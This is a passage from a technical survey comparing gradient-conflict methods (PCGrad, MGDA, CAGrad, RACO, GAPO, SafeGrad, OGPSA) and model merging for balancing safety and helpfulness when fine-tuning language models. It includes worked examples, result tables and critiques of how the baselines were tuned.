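
with values outside the range from 0 to 1 cut off at its ends. In the example this is 26.5/29, or 0.91, and both losses fall by $0.78\eta$. The equality is no accident. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, prove that MGDA makes equal progress on all objectives whose weights lie strictly between 0 and 1.

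Requiring equal progress here makes the helpfulness loss fall at one fifteenth of the rate it could have. The update can also never be longer than the shortest gradient, because MGDA can always put all the weight on that gradient. So once a model has nearly finished learning one objective, it almost stops learning the other. That probably explains why MGDA did so badly at understanding in the coloured-grid audit.

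CAGrad (conflict-averse gradient descent) stays closer to the average. Chen and colleagues describe it as a search for the direction that gives the worst-off objective the most progress, among directions within a set distance of the average gradient $g_0$. That distance is $c\|g_0\|$, where the trainer picks $c$ between 0 and 1. In practice the software finds a mixture of the gradients, $G_p$, that best helps the worst-off objective, and adds it at a fixed length:

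$$G_0=g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{G_p}{\|G_p\|}$$

At $c=0$ this is plain averaging. At $c=0.4$ in the example, safety is so much worse off that the correction uses only $g_s$, and the update becomes $0.5\,g_h+1.46\,g_s$.

| Rule | Resulting weight on safety | Change in safety loss | Change in helpfulness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.50 | +0.25η | −11.75η |
| PCGrad | 0.70 | −0.455η | −11.375η |
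| CAGrad, c = 0.4 | 0.74 | −0.71η | −10.31η |
| MGDA | 0.91 | −0.78η | −0.78η |

All three rules prevent the hidden rise in the safety loss. So does any fixed weight between 0.6 and 0.94.

The rules differ more in where they stop. In the earlier example of two parabolas, the gradients are exactly opposed everywhere between the two optima at −1 and 1, so PCGrad removes both completely and the model stays where it is. A run that starts at $\theta=3$ ends at about 1, and one that starts at −3 ends at about −1, so the starting point determines the compromise. MGDA does the same, while CAGrad continues to the weighted sum's solution at zero, only more slowly. As Yu and colleagues point out, noise makes it unlikely that real training would stop completely in this way, but a run could still slow down far from the compromise the trainer wanted.

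### Fixed weights as a rival

With two objectives, each of these methods updates the model using a weighted sum of their gradients, so it can do better than fixed weights only by changing the weights at the right times. This could help, since safety may need protection early in training but not later. Two studies from 2022 tested whether these methods do better in practice.

Kurin and colleagues compared training on an equally weighted sum of the task losses with PCGrad, MGDA and several other methods. The tasks included reading overlapping digits, recognising 40 attributes of faces, interpreting street scenes and controlling a simulated robot. No method consistently beat the sum when the sum was trained with standard protections against overfitting. Yu and colleagues had reported a gain of more than 30 percentage points for PCGrad in robot learning. On the ten-task version of the same benchmark,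 Kurin and colleagues found that the sum did about as well as PCGrad after they stabilised training, partly by normalising the rewards. They suggest that the other methods help mostly by slowing overfitting, which techniques that need less computation also do.

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tuned the weighted sum much more thoroughly. They trained 120-million-parameter models to translate English into French and Chinese, using nine data mixtures and six learning rates, or 54 runs in all. The best of these runs formed a trade-off curve between the two languages. The results for PCGrad, MGDA and the other methods all fell on that curve, so none beat the weighted sum.

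In most of those runs, the weights the methods assigned hardly changed, so the methods were in effect using fixed weights that nobody had chosen. This became a disadvantage when Xin and colleagues replaced Chinese with Romanian, which had far less data. The methods kept nearly equal weights, and a fixed split of about 30 to 70 did better than all of them on new sentences in both languages.

Xin and colleagues also show how easily a weak baseline can make a new method look good. Researchers often try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. Shifting this grid of rates changed the best result six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did. Repeating an experiment with several seeds therefore does little to protect against a badly tuned baseline.

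Neither study trained a model for safety, and both used small models. Hu and colleagues also showed, using a linear network, that a weighted sum can miss a balanced solution that gradient methods find, although their example needed three objectives. So language models may be an exception. Showing that they are would require tuning the weighted baseline as carefully as the proposed method.

### RACO and the BeaverTails frontier

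Chen and colleagues' method, RACO, applies CAGrad to two DPO losses, one for each of BeaverTails' rankings. It replaces CAGrad's plain average with an average that uses the user's weights. It also clips each objective's share of the correction so that it doesn't exceed the weight the user gave that objective.

RACO rescales the clipped correction to its full length, which weakens the effect of clipping. Suppose a user gives safety a weight of 0.2 in the running example, with $c=0.4$. The whole correction goes to safety, so rescaling undoes the clipping. The final update is $0.8\,g_h+1.78\,g_s$, which amounts to a weight of 0.69 on safety. Clipping changes the correction's direction only when the correction is split between both objectives.

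Chen and colleagues prove that any point where RACO settles is a critical point of the user's weighted loss, and therefore also Pareto-critical. The same is true of plain gradient descent on the weighted loss. Their bound on how long this takes is larger for RACO than for plain weighting, by a factor of 1.2 at $c=0.4$ and 2.8 at $c=0.8$. RACO may well reach a better critical point, since a large model's loss can have many, but the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

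Those experiments compared RACO with a weighted sum of the DPO losses and with AMoPO, another method that needs no reward model. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with about 4 billion parameters each, and ran each method at five helpfulness weights from 0.2 to 0.8. As scored by BeaverTails' own judge models, RACO gave a better trade-off than the other two methods across the four models, though at high harmlessness weights it traded a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness.

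The direct comparisons are less one-sided. GPT-5.1 judged pairs of answers at three of the weights, giving priority to harmlessness. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won 53% to 77% of the time against both rivals on every model. At the lower weights, it won 43% to 79% of the time. The percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts. If that was the size, any win rate between about 39% and 61% could be due to chance, and only about a third of the results fall outside that range.

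Chen and colleagues ran all the methods at the same five weights, which is a fairer test than most papers offer. But they chose $c$ separately for different models, from 0.4 to 0.8, and stopped the sweep of weights at 0.8. If one gradient is much longer than the other, the useful weights may be above 0.8, and a plain sum with a safety weight of 0.9 or 0.95 might have filled in part of the frontier.

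### GAPO balances lengths

Li and colleagues designed GAPO for reinforcement learning with separate helpfulness and harmlessness rewards. GAPO divides each gradient by its length raised to a power $p$, then applies MGDA. They tried $p=1$ and $p=2$.

With two objectives and $p=1$, both gradients have length one after rescaling, and the shortest mixture of two such vectors weights them equally, whatever the angle between them. GAPO then averages the gradients' directions, which corrects gradient imbalance without detecting conflicts. In the running example, this puts 0.83 of the weight on safety when the weights are applied to the original gradients. With $p=2$, progress on each objective is proportional to its gradient's squared length. PCGrad has the same property whenever the gradients conflict, so at those steps the two methods move in the same direction.

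Li and colleagues tested GAPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. These are the results on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, scored by the same reward models that they used in training:

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 |
| Adaptive reward weights | 6.93 | 6.08 |
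| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 |

GAPO beats the other combined methods on both scores, but that comparison leaves out a fixed weighted sum. A second experiment adds user-chosen weights to GAPO and compares it with fixed weighted sums at reward weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. GAPO usually did better at the two middle weights and slightly worse at the two extremes. The same weight has a different effect in each method because only GAPO equalises the gradients first. Four points on each curve are too few to establish whether another fixed weight would have matched GAPO in the middle.

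### Protecting one objective from the other

PCGrad alters both gradients, whereas SafeGrad, Yi and colleagues' method for fine-tuning services, alters only the gradient of the user's task. If that gradient opposes the safety gradient, SafeGrad removes the opposing part and then adds the safety gradient with a weight $\rho$, normally 1. To first order, the user's data can then no longer slow progress on safety.

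When 5% to 25% of the examples in the user's data were harmful, Gemma 3 4B models trained with SafeGrad gave unsafe answers to 4.0% of harmful prompts on average, compared with 22.8% for models trained on the user's data with safety examples mixed in. Accuracy on the user's task was nearly the same, at 93.7% and 94.2% respectively. With 25% harmful examples, the unsafe answer rates were 4.2% and 37.5%.

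The mixing baseline was at a large disadvantage, though, because it added only 100 safety examples to 1,000 user examples, about 9% of the data. SafeGrad drew a separate safety batch at every step and gave it the same weight as the user's batch. It also used a richer safety loss, which trains the model to match all of the original model's output probabilities instead of imitating written refusals. In a test with 20% harmful data, replacing that loss with ordinary imitation raised the share of SafeGrad's answers that were unsafe from 4.4% to 11.7%.

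Yi and colleagues varied the loss, the number of safety examples and $\rho$, but always kept the projection. Their highest setting, $\rho=100$, gives a rough idea of what would happen without it, because the safety gradient's weight is then so large that the projection adds little unless the user's gradient is hundreds of times as long. Raising $\rho$ from 0.5 to 100 lowered unsafe answers from 4.4% to as little as 3.4% and reduced accuracy by about one point. Simply adding the two gradients, with a large weight on the safety gradient, would probably have defended the model about as well.

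The opposite arrangement protects general ability from safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called OGPSA. It computes one gradient on a set of helpfulness examples and another on a set of truthfulness examples, with 100 to 200 examples in each set. It then removes the component along those two directions from every safety gradient. In the running example, the safety gradient becomes $g_s+0.06\,g_h$, which lowers the safety loss by $0.91\eta$ and leaves helpfulness unchanged.

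Unlike PCGrad, OGPSA does this whether or not the gradients conflict. If the cosine were +0.3, an ordinary safety step would lower the helpfulness loss by $1.5\eta$, and OGPSA would remove that benefit. The reference gradients go out of date as the model changes, so the software recomputes them every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in supervised fine-tuning.

The table shows results after fine-tuning on safety demonstrations and then DPO. The first number in each cell is the score on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful prompts, and the second is accuracy at following precise instructions.

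| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 / 64.3 | 56.6 / 67.3 |
| Safety data only | 95.5 / 51.9 | 99.9 / 43.3 |
| Safety and general data mixed | 73.2 / 56.9 | 75.7 / 59.2 |
| OGPSA | 97.1 / 64.0 | 94.5 / 57.7 |

OGPSA beats both alternatives on both measures for Qwen. For Llama, it recovers some ability but loses some safety, and it scores 45.8 on WildChat, another safety test, compared with 59.4 for safety-only training.

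Sun and colleagues average the relative gain over the starting model across ten tests. OGPSA raises this average from 34.0% after ordinary safety training to 42.7% for Qwen, and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama. The average is misleading because relative changes exaggerate small differences between low scores. On SimpleQA, a test of hard factual questions, Qwen's accuracy was 0.5% after ordinary safety training and 3.0% with OGPSA, and this difference supplies about 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement. For Llama, SimpleQA supplies 15.8 points, more than the whole improvement of 13.2. The gains in following instructions are more convincing.

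Sun and colleagues tested the mixed baseline at only one ratio, 10,000 safety examples to 10,000 general ones. For Llama, training on that mix gave better instruction-following than OGPSA but much worse safety, which is what too much general data would produce. A mix with less general data might have come close to OGPSA. For Qwen, the gap between the mix and OGPSA is large enough that another ratio seems less likely to close it.

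### Surgery and skipping attention heads together

Cai and colleagues also combined PCGrad with CAST, their method of training only the quarter of a model's attention heads with the least conflict. In each cell, the first number is average general ability and the second is average safety.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
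| All heads, PCGrad | 59.7 / 89.8 | 74.1 / 77.0 | 38.6 / 58.9 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter, PCGrad | 64.8 / 89.7 | 74.2 / 80.4 | 36.5 / 65.4 |

On Llama, PCGrad recovered 23 points of general ability and lost less than one point of safety, but training a randomly chosen quarter of the heads without gradient surgery recovered 21 points and made the model safer. PCGrad on all heads lowered safety by 12 points on Qwen and 14 on Mistral, and simply giving more weight to general ability might have done the same. Adding PCGrad to a random quarter of Qwen's heads lowered general ability from 70.5 to 57.7.

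The PCGrad runs had another advantage over ordinary fine-tuning because they used a gradient computed from 500 MMLU questions. Mistral's MMLU accuracy rose from 47.0% before safety training to 53.1% after it, so the model may well have learned directly from those questions. No baseline added the same 500 questions to the ordinary training data and tried a few weights for them, so the results don't separate the effect of gradient surgery from the effect of extra data.

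### Time, memory and noise

Most methods that adjust conflicting gradients need a separate backward pass for each objective, instead of one on the total loss. When safety and helpfulness have separate examples, this doesn't necessarily double the computation, because each pass covers only part of the batch. When two rewards score the same answers, each answer needs two backward passes.

In Xin and colleagues' translation models, MGDA slowed training from 11.5 steps per second to 4.8. A model with four times as many layers, trained on a plain weighted sum of the losses, ran at 5.5 steps per second and did better on both languages. The slowdown from these methods grows with the number of tasks. With 40 face attributes, Kurin and colleagues found that PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum. On a benchmark of 50 robot tasks, the sum took roughly 15 hours and PCGrad took more than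 a week.

The overheads for language models are smaller, since there are usually only two objectives:

| Method | Cost | Ordinary fine-tuning, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OGPSA | 2 h 56 min | 1 h 49 min |
| SafeGrad, imitation loss | 14.4 GB-hours | 7.3 GB-hours |
| SafeGrad, matching the original model | 27.7 GB-hours | 7.3 GB-hours |

OGPSA was still faster than mixing in 10,000 general examples, which took 4 hours and 5 minutes. CAST's extra computation happens before training. Mapping one attention head takes about a minute, so Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads would take about 17 hours on a single processor.

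Memory can be a bigger obstacle. Each stored gradient has one number per trainable parameter, so it takes up about 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per number. GAPO avoids this by using only the last layer's gradients to set the objectives' weights, though the last layer may not be representative of the others. LoRA mostly removes the problem because it trains far fewer parameters.

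Noise is harder to fix. In the running example, suppose that only 4% of each measured gradient's squared length is signal. The true cosine of −0.3 is then measured as about −0.012, so PCGrad removes almost nothing even though the gradients conflict. The weight on safety rises only from 0.50 to 0.51, and the safety loss still goes up by about $0.22\eta$ per step. A fixed weight of 0.7 would work as well as before, because it doesn't depend on detecting the conflict.

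The opposite error, seeing a conflict between two unrelated objectives, does less damage. When their gradients appear to conflict by chance, the cosine similarity between them is so close to zero that PCGrad hardly changes the update.

### Merging separately trained models

A developer can also avoid combined updates by training one model for safety and another for helpfulness, from the same starting point, and averaging their parameters. The developer can adjust each model's share of the average after training, so two runs give a range of compromises, whereas training on a weighted sum of the two objectives requires a new run for each weighting.

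Averaging works badly when the objectives depend on different parameters to different degrees. Take a model with two parameters and these losses:

$$L_s=\tfrac12\left[10(x-1)^2+(y-1)^2\right],\qquad L_h=\tfrac12\left[(x+1)^2+10(y+1)^2\right]$$

The safety-only model ends at (1, 1) and the helpfulness-only model at (−1, −1). Their average is (0, 0), where each loss is 5.5. Joint training with equal weights ends at about (0.82, −0.82), where each loss is 1.8. It sets $x$ mostly to suit safety and $y$ mostly to suit helpfulness, which a uniform average can't do.

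Li and colleagues found a similar result. They used a method called Rewarded Soups to merge the two single-reward Mistral models from the table above in four proportions. GAPO and the fixed weighted sum both gave better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than any of the merged models. Merging might work better with less extreme models, since the harmlessness-only model refused most prompts.

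Sun and colleagues tried a milder approach, averaging a safety-trained model with the model it started from. For Qwen, the merged model scored 73.4 on StrongReject and 60.4% on instruction following, worse than OGPSA on both. For Llama, it scored 83.3 and 62.1%, which is less safe than OGPSA but better at following instructions. The merged model also beat the mixed-data model on both tests for both Qwen and Llama. Merging needed no general data or extra training.
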